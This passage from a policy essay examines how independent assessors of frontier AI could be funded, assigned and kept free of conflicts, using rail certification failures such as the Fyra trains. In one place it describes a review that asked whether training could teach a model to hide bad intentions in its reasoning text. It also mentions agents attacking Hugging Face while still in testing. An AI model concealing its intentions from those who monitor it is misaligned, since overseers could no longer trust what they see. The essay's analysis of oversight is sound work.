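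Having someone else buy the credits would have solved only a small part of the problem. OpenAI also let the team use the model at ten times the original rate and without the filters that had blocked some of its cybersecurity work, which no one else could have done. The team could hardly have used a competitor's model instead, since that would have meant sending the competitor OpenAI's confidential transcripts.

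### Pooled funds, levies and assignment

The plan in Tech Policy Press would have leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million per company on the plan's figures from 2025. A single contribution of $10 million would pay for the credits in 25 inquiries like METR's.

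An independent nonprofit would run the fund and, after a set period, rotate assessors who work with a single company. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum could recruit the first members and provide the initial funding. This would get the fund started quickly, but developers who can stop contributing could still collectively put pressure on it.

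A compulsory levy would remove that threat. It would be harder to avoid if it were based on the cost of training and running models rather than on capital spending, because a developer that rents its computers may have little capital spending. Brundage and colleagues would wait until AAL-3 to have someone other than the developer pay the assessor, but this change does not seem to need any new technology.

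A fund also needs the power to secure access for its assessors. If the developer can refuse access, an assessor paid by the fund still has to stay on good terms with the developer. The law would have to require developers to admit whomever the fund appoints, as the Gujarat plants had to accept the auditors assigned to them.

Schwab argues in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that a developer who pays an assessor and decides whether to rehire it has significant leverage over the findings. Schwab mainly proposes that an independent body accredit assessors, though developers might keep choosing their own for a transitional period of perhaps 18 months. But accreditation alone would leave much of that leverage in place, because developers could still choose among the accredited assessors. Applicants on EU railways choose among accredited NoBos in this way,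 and the plants in Gujarat chose among certified auditors.

Having a regulator assign the assessor would go further, but there are few examples to copy. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly. California's governor signed the state's two laws on AI assessors in September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). These laws should at least produce lists of candidates. An authority could later assign assessors from such a list, but neither law requires it to.

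Fixed terms would help under any of these systems. Gujarat's three-year limit stopped a firm from staying with a plant too long, but the plant could still dismiss it sooner, so an assessor needs a guaranteed minimum term as well as a maximum. For frontier AI, a single term of about three years that neither side could end early or renew might work well. It would give the assessor time to learn the developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors have a lot to learn about a client. A renewable term would give the assessor a reason to become more lenient as the end approached.

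### Can a regulator choose better?

A regulator might assign assessors badly. Schwab wants New York's new AI office to develop accreditation criteria, but says the office currently lacks the expertise. An office like that could send a specialist in computer security to judge a biological risk. It could also favour the industry it oversees. Schwab notes that the US aviation regulator gradually let Boeing's own employees do more of the certification work, and that this contributed to poor scrutiny of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. If one office assigns every assessor, its mistakes affect every developer, whereas developers who choose their own assessors will at least not all make the same mistakes.

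Drawing lots would solve part of this problem. The authority could keep a separate list for each kind of work, remove anyone with a conflict of interest, and hold a public draw among the rest. Officials would then have little chance to favour a developer when the assessor is selected, although they could still decide who gets on the lists. In the Gujarat trial, the researchers assigned the auditors, so the trial does not show how well a government office would do it alone.

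If there are few qualified assessors, a draw may also have only two or three names in it, or none with time to spare. Good pay would help attract more. More auditors volunteered for the Gujarat scheme than it could use, probably because the fee was high for the market. The authority could also let a developer reject one name for a stated reason, such as a lawsuit between the developer and that assessor, but an unlimited right to reject names would give the choice back to the developer.

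Letting developers choose is also a poor defence against a captured regulator, which could ignore bad reports no matter who commissioned them. It would be safer for one body to draw the assessors' names, a separate fund to pay them and a third party to repeat a sample of the tests. A developer would then have to influence all three to be sure of a lenient assessment. Dividing the work this way would, however, require more administration and give more people access to the developer's secrets.

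Illinois could try the last of these before changing who hires the auditors. Its audits begin in 2028, and the state could have a second team repeat parts of a few randomly chosen audits. Legislators would probably have to amend the act first, because the second team would need the same access as the first, and the act lets developers redact what state officials see.

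## What should happen when assessors and industry hire each other's staff?

An assessor that takes no money from developers may still employ people who used to work for one, or who hope to. An engineer who moves from a developer to an assessor may have to review former colleagues' work, and may go easy on friends, have the same blind spots or still own stock in the company. Someone who left on bad terms may be too harsh. An employee who wants a job at the developer already has a reason to please it. Unlike a former job, which appears on a CV, that hope may stay secret until long after the report comes out.

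### What the rules say

The European Union rail directive says little about staff moving between assessors and industry. Article 31 bars designers from assessing their own products, and this presumably still applies to an engineer who has left the manufacturer. But it sets no waiting period before that engineer may assess the manufacturer's other trains. Article 32 forbids a NoBo to tie the pay of its managers or assessors to the number or results of their assessments, but does not mention a salary that a future employer might offer. A job offer could count as an "inducement" under Article 31, but the rule could be enforced only if someone discovered the offer.

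ISO/IEC 17065, the certification standard for NoBos, adds two duties. Staff must declare past and present ties to suppliers and designers. People who gave consultancy on a product may not review it or decide on its certificate for a period set by the certifier. Two years is common, according to a note in the standard. Ricardo cites this part of the standard in its letter on impartiality but gives no period. ISO/IEC 17021-1, for certifiers of management systems, recognises a minimum of two years for former consultants to a client.

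The rules for medical devices are stricter. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), a notified body may not assign a client's former employee or consultant to that client, or to any company in the same group, for three years. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and answers* (2025), guidance from the member states' authorities, says notified bodies "should usually hire" people from industry because assessors need at least two years' experience with the devices or technology. It adds that nobody may ever assess a device they were directly involved in designing or making.

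Other laws cover staff who leave. The EU's Staff Regulations apply to officials of the EU Agency for Railways, which authorises trains and audits NoBos. Former officials must report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the Agency's interests, the Agency can forbid it or set conditions. The rail directive has no such rule for a NoBo's inspectors, who could certify a manufacturer's equipment and then immediately go to work for that manufacturer.

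The United States and the EU both have rules for financial auditors who move to companies they have audited. The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 stops a firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or top finance officer recently worked on its audit for that firm. The EU's audit directive instead makes the lead auditor wait before taking a senior management job at the client.

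| Rule | Who is moving | Period | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail directive, Articles 31 and 32 | Industry staff joining a NoBo | None stated | NoBo, its managers and its assessors |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Former consultants on a product | Set by the certifier, often two years | Certifier |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Former consultants to a client | At least two years | Certifier |
| EU medical device regulation | Former employees of a client and consultants to it | Three years | Notified body |
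| EU Staff Regulations | Officials leaving an EU institution or agency | Two years, with permission possible | The official |
| Sarbanes–Oxley Act | Auditors taking a top job at the client | One year before the audit begins | Audit firm |
| EU audit directive | Lead auditors taking a senior job at the client | One year, or two for listed companies and banks | The auditor |

The American rule makes the audit firm give up the client because of a choice that its former employee and the client made. This gives the firm a good reason to notice which of its people are talking to clients about jobs. In AI, a developer could use the same rule to get rid of a strict assessor by hiring one of its senior people, because the law would then disqualify the assessor.

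### Studies of people who changed sides

Researchers have studied these moves mostly in finance and government, and their results conflict. Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals*, found that American companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director reported larger abnormal accruals than companies without one. Abnormal accruals are adjustments to profit that the state of the business does not readily explain. The companies with a former partner were also more likely to narrowly meet analysts' forecasts. But Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005), in *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality*, found no sign of worse accounts at companies that had hired finance executives straight from their auditor. Because companies choose whom to hire, neither study can show that the hiring itself changed the accounts.

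In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) followed credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings with another agency's ratings of the same company, and found that the analysts had become more generous to their future employers shortly before moving.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found something similar at the US patent office. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when the firms were recruiting. A rule that applied only to people who moved would miss the examiners who hoped to move but never did.

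The prospect of a job can also make people stricter. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts. It measured how tough each case was, for instance by whether it named the chief executive. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the Commission had generally been tougher, although there were some signs of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that investment banks were more likely to hire the Moody's analysts whose ratings had been more accurate.

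One possible explanation is that employers reward skill when they can see it. A defence firm can look up how a government lawyer handled a case, but few people check whether an examiner should have granted a patent. If this explanation is right, an AI assessor could improve its staff's incentives by publishing its findings with the names of the people who made them. Developers would then know who was good at finding flaws, and might want to hire them for that skill. However, the most likely next employer for these staff is the company they assess, as it was for the credit analysts who became more generous. That company's executives may not want a strict evaluator, though its safety team may well want one.

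### Moves between AI developers and assessors

Several leading AI assessors once worked for developers. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to found METR, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the UK AI Security Institute. Benton left Anthropic for METR and announced the move two weeks later in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Josh Engels left Google DeepMind at about the same time, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026), and METR now lists Engels among its technical staff. Moves from assessors to developers are harder to trace, probably because people seldom write publicly about leaving a small nonprofit for a better-paid job.

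Assessors could hardly avoid hiring from AI developers. METR has 35 staff and offers salaries of up to $503,000, and Barnes said a lack of people, not money, limits its growth. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because a role with no counterpart "can't be audited". Most people who have done those jobs at the frontier did them at a developer.

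Former insiders can also help an assessor know which answers to doubt. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, it asked whether training had put pressure on the reasoning text the model writes before it answers. Such pressure could teach a model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had done only one interview by the time it wrote the review. Someone who had recently worked on that training might have spotted the problem sooner, though a confidentiality agreement could have stopped them from explaining how they knew.

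Benton's post shows why a recent employee is still an awkward choice to review the same company. Benton names a former manager at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, and describes former colleagues with sympathy, but also warns that the industry is heading towards "an unprecedented level of risk" for everyone else. Critics could therefore suspect Benton of being too kind to Anthropic, and Anthropic could suspect Benton of being too harsh. The post has no information on whether Benton still owns Anthropic shares or will stay out of METR's reviews of the company.

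An assessor's shares in a former employer may matter more than friendships there, because developers pay staff partly in equity that employees often cannot sell when they leave. Equity can also give the company power over former employees. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents let it cancel departing employees' vested equity if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the provision after the report and said it had never used it. An assessor bound by such a promise could lose a large sum for honestly reporting a former employer's failings.

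The assessors' published rules cover some of this. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in its evaluation. It sets no waiting period for former employees who have sold their shares. As worded, it also would not exclude someone who holds shares in a rival and might gain from a harsh report. The Medical Device Coordination Group tells notified bodies to consider relatives' interests and shares in a client's competitors as well, but lets them treat investment funds differently.

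METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It promises to mitigate conflicts of interest in its assessments where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports. It has disclosed some small ones. A footnote in the 2025 review says that a few METR staff had commented informally on earlier drafts of the Anthropic report they were about to review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes at length how the two sides worked together, but does not mention the reviewers' former employers or shareholdings. Under METR's policy, this should mean that no conflicts remained, but readers have to infer that, when one more sentence in the report could have told them.

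The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its staff also come under the civil service's rules on outside jobs. These can require them to get permission for a new job for up to two years after they leave.

### People who join an assessor

Recusal, which means keeping a person out of a particular assessment, need not leave an assessor short of staff. Suppose an assessor has 30 technical staff and has hired nine of them from three developers in the past three years, three from each. A three-year bar on assessing a former employer would remove three people from each developer's assessment and leave 27. All nine could still assess the other two developers. The bar would cause a problem only if one of the three was the assessor's sole expert in, say, biological weapons. A rule that kept recent industry staff out of all assessments would leave only 21 people for each one.

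A three-year bar, however, would keep Benton away from Anthropic until 2029, when much of what Benton knows about the company will be out of date, though it would have let Barnes assess OpenAI from 2025, before METR's inquiry there. Under American audit rules, a client's former employee who becomes a partner in the audit firm may not take part in an audit of any period when they worked for the client. An AI assessor could likewise bar people from reviewing any model that their former employer was developing while they worked there. This bar would often end sooner than three years, because developers replace their models quickly.

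But a new model may reuse much of the old one's code and training methods, so the person could still be reviewing their own work. It seems sensible to add a minimum wait of one year for anyone who makes judgements, and a permanent bar on reviewing one's own work. During that year the person could still tell the team which documents to ask for, as far as their confidentiality agreement allows.

Selling the shares removes the financial interest completely, but assessors may have to wait until the company arranges a sale. Disclosure alone, which Brundage and colleagues would accept from everyone except the lead auditor, seems too weak for large holdings. An assessor with $5 million in a developer's shares would lose $100,000 if a bad report cut their value by 2%, and readers who knew about the holding could do little except trust the report less. It would be safer to keep assessors with large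 holdings out of that developer's assessments until they have sold. Tax can also make selling expensive. US federal officials who must sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest can postpone the capital gains tax by moving the money into approved investments, and legislators could offer AI assessors the same relief.

The assessor should also check what its staff declare. The Medical Device Coordination Group says that declarations are not enough by themselves. It expects staff to make a general declaration, renewed from time to time, and another for each project, and it expects the notified body to verify them. For an organisation of 35 people, these checks might take a few days a year.

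### People who stay too long, or leave

Rotation limits the ties that assessors form with a client during the work. In American auditing, the lead partner must leave a client after five years and stay away for another five. An AI assessor would probably want shorter terms, since its staff may work much more closely with a developer. Each replacement has to learn a new company's systems, so a small assessor could rotate the person who signs the report more often than its specialists.

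Secondment makes the problem worse. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators who get a badge and a desk and go to Friday drinks would find it hard to criticise people who had almost become their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Short placements would help, especially if a colleague who had stayed outside made the final judgement. Engineers whom a developer lends to an assessor are a harder case, because they expect to return. They could help build tests but should not judge their own employer.

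A long ban on assessors joining developers they have assessed could do harm. A senior assessor who has worked on all the leading developers could not join any of them, and talented people might refuse the assessor's job. METR could pay departing staff to wait, but a year's leave on its top salary would cost it half a million dollars. It could not forbid the move by contract, because California law voids most contracts that stop employees from joining another company. A law could instead bar developers, for a year after an assessment, from hiring anyone who led or signed it. This would bind the richer party, affect only a few people and give developers no way to disqualify an assessor by hiring its staff.

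Everyone else could move freely if they told their employer as soon as job talks began and stopped work on that developer's assessment the same day. Some would not disclose the talks, so the assessor also needs a check after they leave. When an analyst leaves a credit rating agency for a company they rated, US law already requires the agency to examine whether the conflict of interest influenced their recent ratings of that company, and to correct them if necessary. An assessor of frontier AI could have a colleague repeat a sample of the departing person's tests and reread the findings they had closed or downgraded in the past year. This would take one person days or weeks.

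## What does a certificate cover, and when does it stop being valid?

Even a competent assessor with no ties to the company can issue a certificate that people misread. A NoBo's certificate confirms that a particular design meets the TSI requirements that applied to it. The accompanying technical file must state the conditions and limits of use and the maintenance the equipment needs. A train can meet all these requirements and still fall short of what the buyer ordered.

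It is less clear whether such a certificate means that the train is safe. Legally, a NoBo may assume that a train that meets the TSIs also meets the EU's general safety requirement. But that assumption is only reliable if the TSIs are adequate, and some of their clauses are vague. One clause required trains to work in the usual weather of the region they were designed for. A standard defined that weather, but there were no specific instructions for designing or testing a train for it.

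Dividing the work among several assessors can leave further gaps. Suppose ice can build up under a train and break off at high speed. The NoBo finds only the general clause about weather, and the DeBo finds no national rule about ice. The AsBo checks that the applicant searched for hazards systematically, but the applicant's engineers may have assumed the manufacturer had dealt with ice. The ISA was hired to assess the signalling equipment. All four reports could be correct even though nobody had examined the hazard from ice.

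### The Fyra trains

The Fyra V250 was a high-speed train that the Italian company AnsaldoBreda built for services between Amsterdam and Brussels. It ran on the Dutch high-speed line for less than five months. The fullest account is *Parlementair onderzoek Fyra* (2015), the report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

EU rules let the manufacturer choose among several certification procedures. For the design, AnsaldoBreda chose a document review combined with tests. For production, it chose periodic audits of its quality management system (the procedures by which it checked its own work) instead of having the NoBo check every train.

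The NoBo was Lloyd's Register Nederland, which had taken over the job after Lloyd's Register bought the original certifier in 2006. The Tweede Kamer's *Stenografisch verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2015) records the testimony of Borger, who led the certification until the end of 2008. Borger said the NoBo gave no advice on the choice, and knew of no project in which the firm had checked every train. A committee member said the European group of NoBos recommended relying on quality-system audits mainly for large numbers of identical products, and there were only 19 Fyras. Borger did not know of this advice and said the rail rules set no minimum number.

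The NoBo examined the design fairly thoroughly. Borger estimated that it spent at least 30% of its time watching and examining tests, and the rest reviewing drawings, calculations and reports. Its staff watched a full-scale crash test of the train's nose and a three-month fatigue test of a bogie, the frame that carries the wheels. It also inspected one train against the legal requirements before issuing the certificates in May 2012.

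The NoBo looked much less closely at production. It carried out nine audits at AnsaldoBreda's factories, one of them after the train had been authorised, and announced them all in advance. The auditors mostly dealt with the project leader and the quality department, and inspected the trains themselves only to a limited extent. They still found some serious problems. In 2009 they saw workers in Naples welding rusty parts and using measuring instruments whose calibration had expired, and concluded that the plant was not competent to build bogies to the required standard. AnsaldoBreda brought in outside experts, and a follow-up audit in 2010 satisfied the NoBo. But nobody could check the finished bogies for the same rust, because workers had already sandblasted and painted them.

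### The two Lloyd's companies

A sister company, Lloyd's Register Rail Europe, was inspecting the same trains for the buyer, a leasing company called NSFSC that belonged to the Dutch railway company NS.

| | Lloyd's Register Nederland | Lloyd's Register Rail Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Client | AnsaldoBreda, the manufacturer | NSFSC, the buyer |
| Question | Does the train meet the legal requirements? | Is AnsaldoBreda building what the contract requires? |
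| Work in the factory | Nine announced audits | Regular inspections over about eight years |
| Power | Could refuse a certificate | Could only report to the buyer |

Jonkers, one of the buyer's inspectors, described that work in another sworn hearing (Tweede Kamer, *Stenografisch verslag van een openbaar verhoor*, 2015). Jonkers said AnsaldoBreda's quality system was perfect on paper, but the workers often did not follow it. The first trains left the factory with 400 to 500 recorded defects each, and the last ones with 200 to 250. If a defect occurred several times in one train, the inspectors counted it once. They found bolts that nobody had tightened, and cables that could rub against other parts. Jonkers thought AnsaldoBreda could have repaired all the recorded defects, given enough time.

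These concerns do not seem to have reached the NoBo through any formal channel. Jonkers said the inspectors' weekly reports, sometimes 40 pages long, went to their colleagues, the project leader and NSFSC. The inquiry's account of the certification does not mention anyone passing them to Lloyd's Register Nederland. The NoBo did notice poor finishing during its own audits. Borger regarded most of this as a matter between AnsaldoBreda and its customer, and said the NoBo had not inspected more strictly because of it.

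The two companies used the same pool of engineers, so some people at the NoBo may have heard about the defects informally. The firm's general rule was that nobody could certify a project they had advised on. The rule was meant to protect the NoBo's judgement, but it did not get the buyer's evidence to the people deciding on the certificate. A NoBo can stay separate from the buyer's inspectors and still ask for their reports in writing.

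The separation was not very strict either. After leading the certification, Borger helped the train operator apply for permission to use the trains. Borger said that the inspectorate knew about this and that the second job involved no influence over the notified body (NoBo). The Dutch accreditation body later refused to accredit Lloyd's because it did both certification and consultancy, although the inspectorate had approved the firm under the same standard in 2010.

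### What the inspectorate relied on

The Dutch transport inspectorate, ILT, authorised the Fyra in July 2012. Its inspector checked whether the file was plausible and asked for more documents on some risks, such as crosswinds. But ILT did not inspect any of the trains or attend a test run as part of the authorisation. It also knew little about how well the NoBo worked. It had not audited the NoBo between 2005 and 2010, and its later audits did not look specifically at the Fyra.

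ILT received several warnings:

- Two of its own inspectors passed on an internet post about burnt circuit boards, faulty door locks and software trouble. The inspector in charge did not verify it, because the train was still being tested.
- Belgium's safety authority reported that the cruise control sometimes let the train go too fast. The inspector concluded that Dutch train protection systems would prevent any danger, and ILT did not reply to the Belgians.
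- ProRail, which manages the Dutch tracks, was concerned about 13 faults in the signalling equipment. It considered each one manageable, but many of the remedies required the driver to do something extra, and together they could lead to mistakes. ProRail advised ILT to limit the permit to a fixed period.

The Dutch regulator, ILT, gave the train a permit with no end date. Belgium's permit was valid only until January 31, 2013, which put pressure on the manufacturer, AnsaldoBreda, to fix the remaining problems. In June 2013, members of the Dutch parliament asked why the Netherlands still authorised a train that Belgium no longer did.

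### Withdrawal and inquiry

On January 15, 2013, a cover panel fell off the underside of a Fyra on its way from Brussels to Amsterdam. Two days later staff found considerable damage to another train, and NS took them all out of service. In the winter weather, large pieces of ice had come loose from the trains and horns had stopped working. In other incidents a door came loose and a cable tore, and AnsaldoBreda attributed both to poor assembly in its own analyses. At the end of May NS decided to abandon the trains permanently.

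AnsaldoBreda blamed the winter damage on incorrect use and a lack of winter precautions by the operator, while NS blamed the design and construction. Engineers from Mott MacDonald, whom NS had hired, found many design flaws in the structure at the ends of the vehicles. Borger said that the NoBo had considered winter weather, but mostly by expert judgement because there were few ways to test for it.

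The inquiry concluded that the system of certification and authorisation had fundamental flaws and did not ensure safety well enough. The inspectorate trusted the NoBo, the NoBo trusted the manufacturer's quality system, and nobody adequately checked whether this trust was justified. When the committee asked the head of ILT who looked at every individual train, she answered, "The manufacturer, I hope." The inquiry also criticised ILT for letting Lloyd's hold several roles in one project. It found that ILT had been allowed to inspect the trains, although the government had told parliament otherwise.

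In its reply, the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Milieu* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu, 2016), the government accepted the criticism of ILT. It said ILT had stepped up its supervision of NoBos since 2013 and now audited every Dutch NoBo once a year. In future, ILT could also inspect trains, test runs and factories where it saw a risk. But the government maintained that independent audits had confirmed that the Fyra's design met the legal safety rules. It agreed with the aim of the inquiry's call to ban NoBos from other roles in the same project, but left open whether to separate the roles by organisation, project or person.

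The government and Mott MacDonald may both be right about the design. A part can meet every written rule and still be too weak for ice if no rule specifies how much ice it must withstand. Checking every train would probably have caught many of the loose bolts and cables, but it might not have prevented the winter damage, because someone would have had to check something the TSIs did not cover.

### When a change needs a new assessment

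A certificate can become outdated even if the train has not changed. When ProRail was upgrading its infrastructure to a newer TSI, it argued that the Fyra's previously acceptable signalling software would not be safe enough after the upgrade. More often, a certificate becomes outdated because the railway changes the certified system itself.

Under Regulation 402/2013, the company proposing a change first asks whether it affects safety. If it does, and no national rule settles the matter, the company's experts decide whether the change is "significant" by considering six criteria. A significant change must go through the full risk assessment process, with an AsBo checking the work. The same criteria work quite well for AI:

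| Criterion | Question for a railway | Question for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of failure | What is the worst credible result, given the other protections in place? | What could the model do if the changed part failed? |
| Novelty | Is this new to the industry or to the company? | Has the developer used this training method or tool before? |
| Complexity | How complicated is the change? | How many other systems can the model now reach? |
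| Monitoring | Can the company observe the system and step in throughout its life? | Can the developer see what the model is doing and stop it? |
| Reversibility | Can the company go back to the old system? | Can the developer withdraw the new version? |
| Additionality | What do recent minor changes add up to? | How far has the model moved from the version that assessors examined? |

The regulation does not attach scores to the criteria, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same change. The company must record its reasons, but it saves time and money if it decides the change is not significant.

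A separate test determines whether a modified train needs a new authorisation. The EU's rail directive requires one if the change takes certain technical values outside the permitted range, if it could make the train less safe overall, or if a technical specification for interoperability (TSI) calls for one. After a change, a railway may therefore have to go back to one assessor but not another.

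### Changes to an AI system

Certifying AI is easier than certifying trains in one respect, because copies of a model file are identical, whereas loose bolts could differ from one Fyra train to the next. An assessor can identify the file by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if anyone alters them. A product name is less reliable because a developer may update a model without renaming it.

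The same file can behave very differently depending on what surrounds it, however, so an assessor should consider several kinds of change.

When a developer updates a model, the assessor should repeat at least a sample of every kind of test, and all the tests on which the old version came close to a danger threshold, because further training can change abilities that it was not meant to affect. Developers update models often, so small changes can add up. Suppose a developer calls in the assessor only if an update raises the success rate on a dangerous task by more than five percentage points. Five updates of four points each would raise it by 20 points without a new assessment. The developer should therefore compare each version with the last one that the assessor examined, not with the previous update.

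If a developer loosens the filter that blocks dangerous requests, earlier results on how well the product refuses such requests no longer hold. Tests of what the model can do with the filter switched off are still valid, because the model has not changed. A report should keep these two kinds of result separate so that a change to the filter does not invalidate all of it.

**Added tools and more attempts.** A model that could only write about hacking may be able to carry it out once it can run code and use the internet. More attempts also raise its chance of success. A model that succeeds at an attack in 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50, so a test that allowed one attempt would be a poor guide to a product that allows 50.

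**Internal use before release.** A developer's staff may use a model before the public can, with fewer filters and access to the company's own code. An assessment of the public product does not cover that use. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In rail, the Fyra train needed a separate clearance from the inspectorate before it could make test runs in the Netherlands. The first clearance lasted a year and set deadlines for fixing open problems, and the inspectorate renewed it four times. AI developers could likewise get a short assessment, with its own conditions and end date, before internal use begins.

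Developers change their products too often for a full reassessment after every change to be practical, but most changes would require only a few tests, many of which the assessor could automate. It is harder to settle who decides which changes matter. A developer that decides this alone has the same incentive as a railway to call a change minor. It would be better for the developer to regularly send the assessor a list of all changes, including those it considers minor, and for the assessor to decide what to retest. Some changes, such as a new model file or a new tool that can act outside the company's systems, should always count as significant.

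### A scope statement for AI assessors

An AI assessor's report should say on its first page what the assessor examined and when the conclusions expire. For an invented model, the statement might read:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Question | Can Example-4 give someone without specialist training substantial help in attacking a company's network? |
| Standard | The developer's safety framework, version 3.1. We did not assess whether the framework is strict enough. |
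| Choice of scope | The developer proposed the scope. We asked to include internal use, and the developer declined. |
| Version | The model file with the hash given in the annex, with safeguards version 212. We tested them from February 1 to 19, 2027. |
| Conditions of use | The public chat service, with web search but without the ability to run code, and at most 20 attempts per task. |
| Evidence | We ran 140 tests, repeated 30 of the developer's tests and read its reports on 400 more. |
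| Taken on trust | The developer told us that customers receive the version we tested. We could not check this. |
| Not examined | Internal use, biological risks, theft of the model, and versions that customers have trained further. Another assessor is examining biological risks. We know of nobody examining the others. |
| Open findings | One. The filter misses some requests in languages other than English. The developer has agreed to fix this by April 30, 2027. |
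| Valid until | August 31, 2027. The conclusions lapse earlier if the developer changes the model file, loosens the safeguards, adds a tool or allows more attempts, unless we confirm them in writing. |
| New information | The developer will send us a list of changes every month and report serious incidents within two days. If we suspend our conclusions, we will say so on our website. |

The "not examined" entry is probably the most useful to a regulator. An assessor can't list everything it left out, but it can list the main risks and say who, if anyone, is covering each. From a similar entry on the Fyra's certificates, ILT would have learned that the NoBo had not inspected every finished train and had not seen the buyer's defect lists. ILT might have ignored this too, but doing so would have been harder to explain afterwards.

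Developers may prefer to publish only the favourable conclusion, so the contract should require a developer that quotes the conclusion to publish the whole scope statement with it. If the developer does not, the contract should let the assessor publish the statement. No entry in the statement needs to reveal how the model works. If the developer considers a detail too sensitive, such as the exact weakness behind an open finding, the assessor can describe it more generally and say that it has done so.

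## What happens when an assessor objects?

An assessor can record an open finding, but somebody has to act on it. Assessors raised serious objections before signalling failures in Wales in 2017 and Hong Kong in 2019. In Wales the assessor dropped its objection after reading a review of an unfinished version of the equipment. In Hong Kong the assessor repeated its warnings. The railway postponed opening the new system but kept running test trains until two of them collided.

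### The fault on the Cambrian lines

The temporary speed limits that disappeared from the Cambrian lines in October 2017 protected seven level crossings, where people needed more time to see a train coming. The control computer lost these limits from its memory whenever it restarted, 10 to 12 times a year. A second computer, GEST, held a copy and had to send it back after each restart.

One small program inside GEST sent the limits to the control computer and updated the signallers' screen to show which limits were in use. RAIB concluded that a corrupted entry in GEST's database had probably stopped this program. The screen therefore kept showing the old limits, marked with green flags, and the signallers found nothing wrong when they checked.

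One small clue was an error message that GEST would have shown briefly on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally works. The other was how the flags came back. After a normal restart they disappear and come back one at a time, but with the program stopped they all come back at once. Nobody had asked the signallers to watch for that. The next morning three drivers passed over the line without reporting anything. The fourth reported a fault, but only after passing the 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h.

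RAIB could not be certain about the database, because staff had deleted its contents and overwritten the event logs while trying to get the trains running again.

Neither the system requirements nor the software requirements stated explicitly that the screen had to get its information by a separate route. Ansaldo STS engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain wrote the software. RAIB thought the team in Spain probably did not know that the routes had to be separate.

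### How the assessor closed its finding

GEST shared its design with equipment for a high-speed line in eastern France, and much of the safety argument for using it in Wales relied on the French work. In a safety report that Network Rail countersigned, Ansaldo STS stated that the French version met its safety requirements but left out that the French design was unfinished.

The ISA, Lloyd's Register Rail, noticed that an independent assessment of the French version was missing and asked for a copy in its most serious finding. Ansaldo STS replied that GEST had no product safety case because the French railway, SNCF, had not required one. Instead, it sent SNCF's comments on a document about the whole French signalling system. SNCF had raised five issues that concerned GEST, and the French project had closed all five.

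According to RAIB, the ISA could then have asked for more evidence, referred the matter to Network Rail's expert panel or closed the finding. It closed the finding on the grounds that an independent party had assessed GEST and no significant issues remained.

However, SNCF had carried out its review before the French line opened, and the design changed after the review. French signallers had no GEST terminal on which to check the limits after a restart, so engineers altered the control computer to keep the limits in permanent memory. The change was meant to avoid an awkward procedure, but it also removed the weakness. The Welsh railway kept the older design, and neither the ISA nor Network Rail knew about the French change.

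The ISA's decision to close the finding was understandable, because SNCF is an experienced railway and the supplier had said that the missing document did not exist. But closing it made the gap much harder for Network Rail's panel to see. RAIB thought the panel might have asked for more assurance if the finding had stayed open, and that a rigorous product safety case, or something equivalent, would probably have exposed the flaw. Hitachi STS, which took over Ansaldo STS, disagreed that such a safety case was feasible, because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software.

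No outside assessor had the job of challenging the documents that contained the crucial omission. The NoBo did not have to examine in detail how GEST worked, because the TSIs do not cover GEST. The ISA had to assess the safety documents, but the papers defining its remit indicate that Network Rail had not asked it to examine GEST's requirements critically. Network Rail had not asked its own review groups to do so either, and RAIB thought the company probably lacked the experience to do it well.

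### The recommendations from Wales

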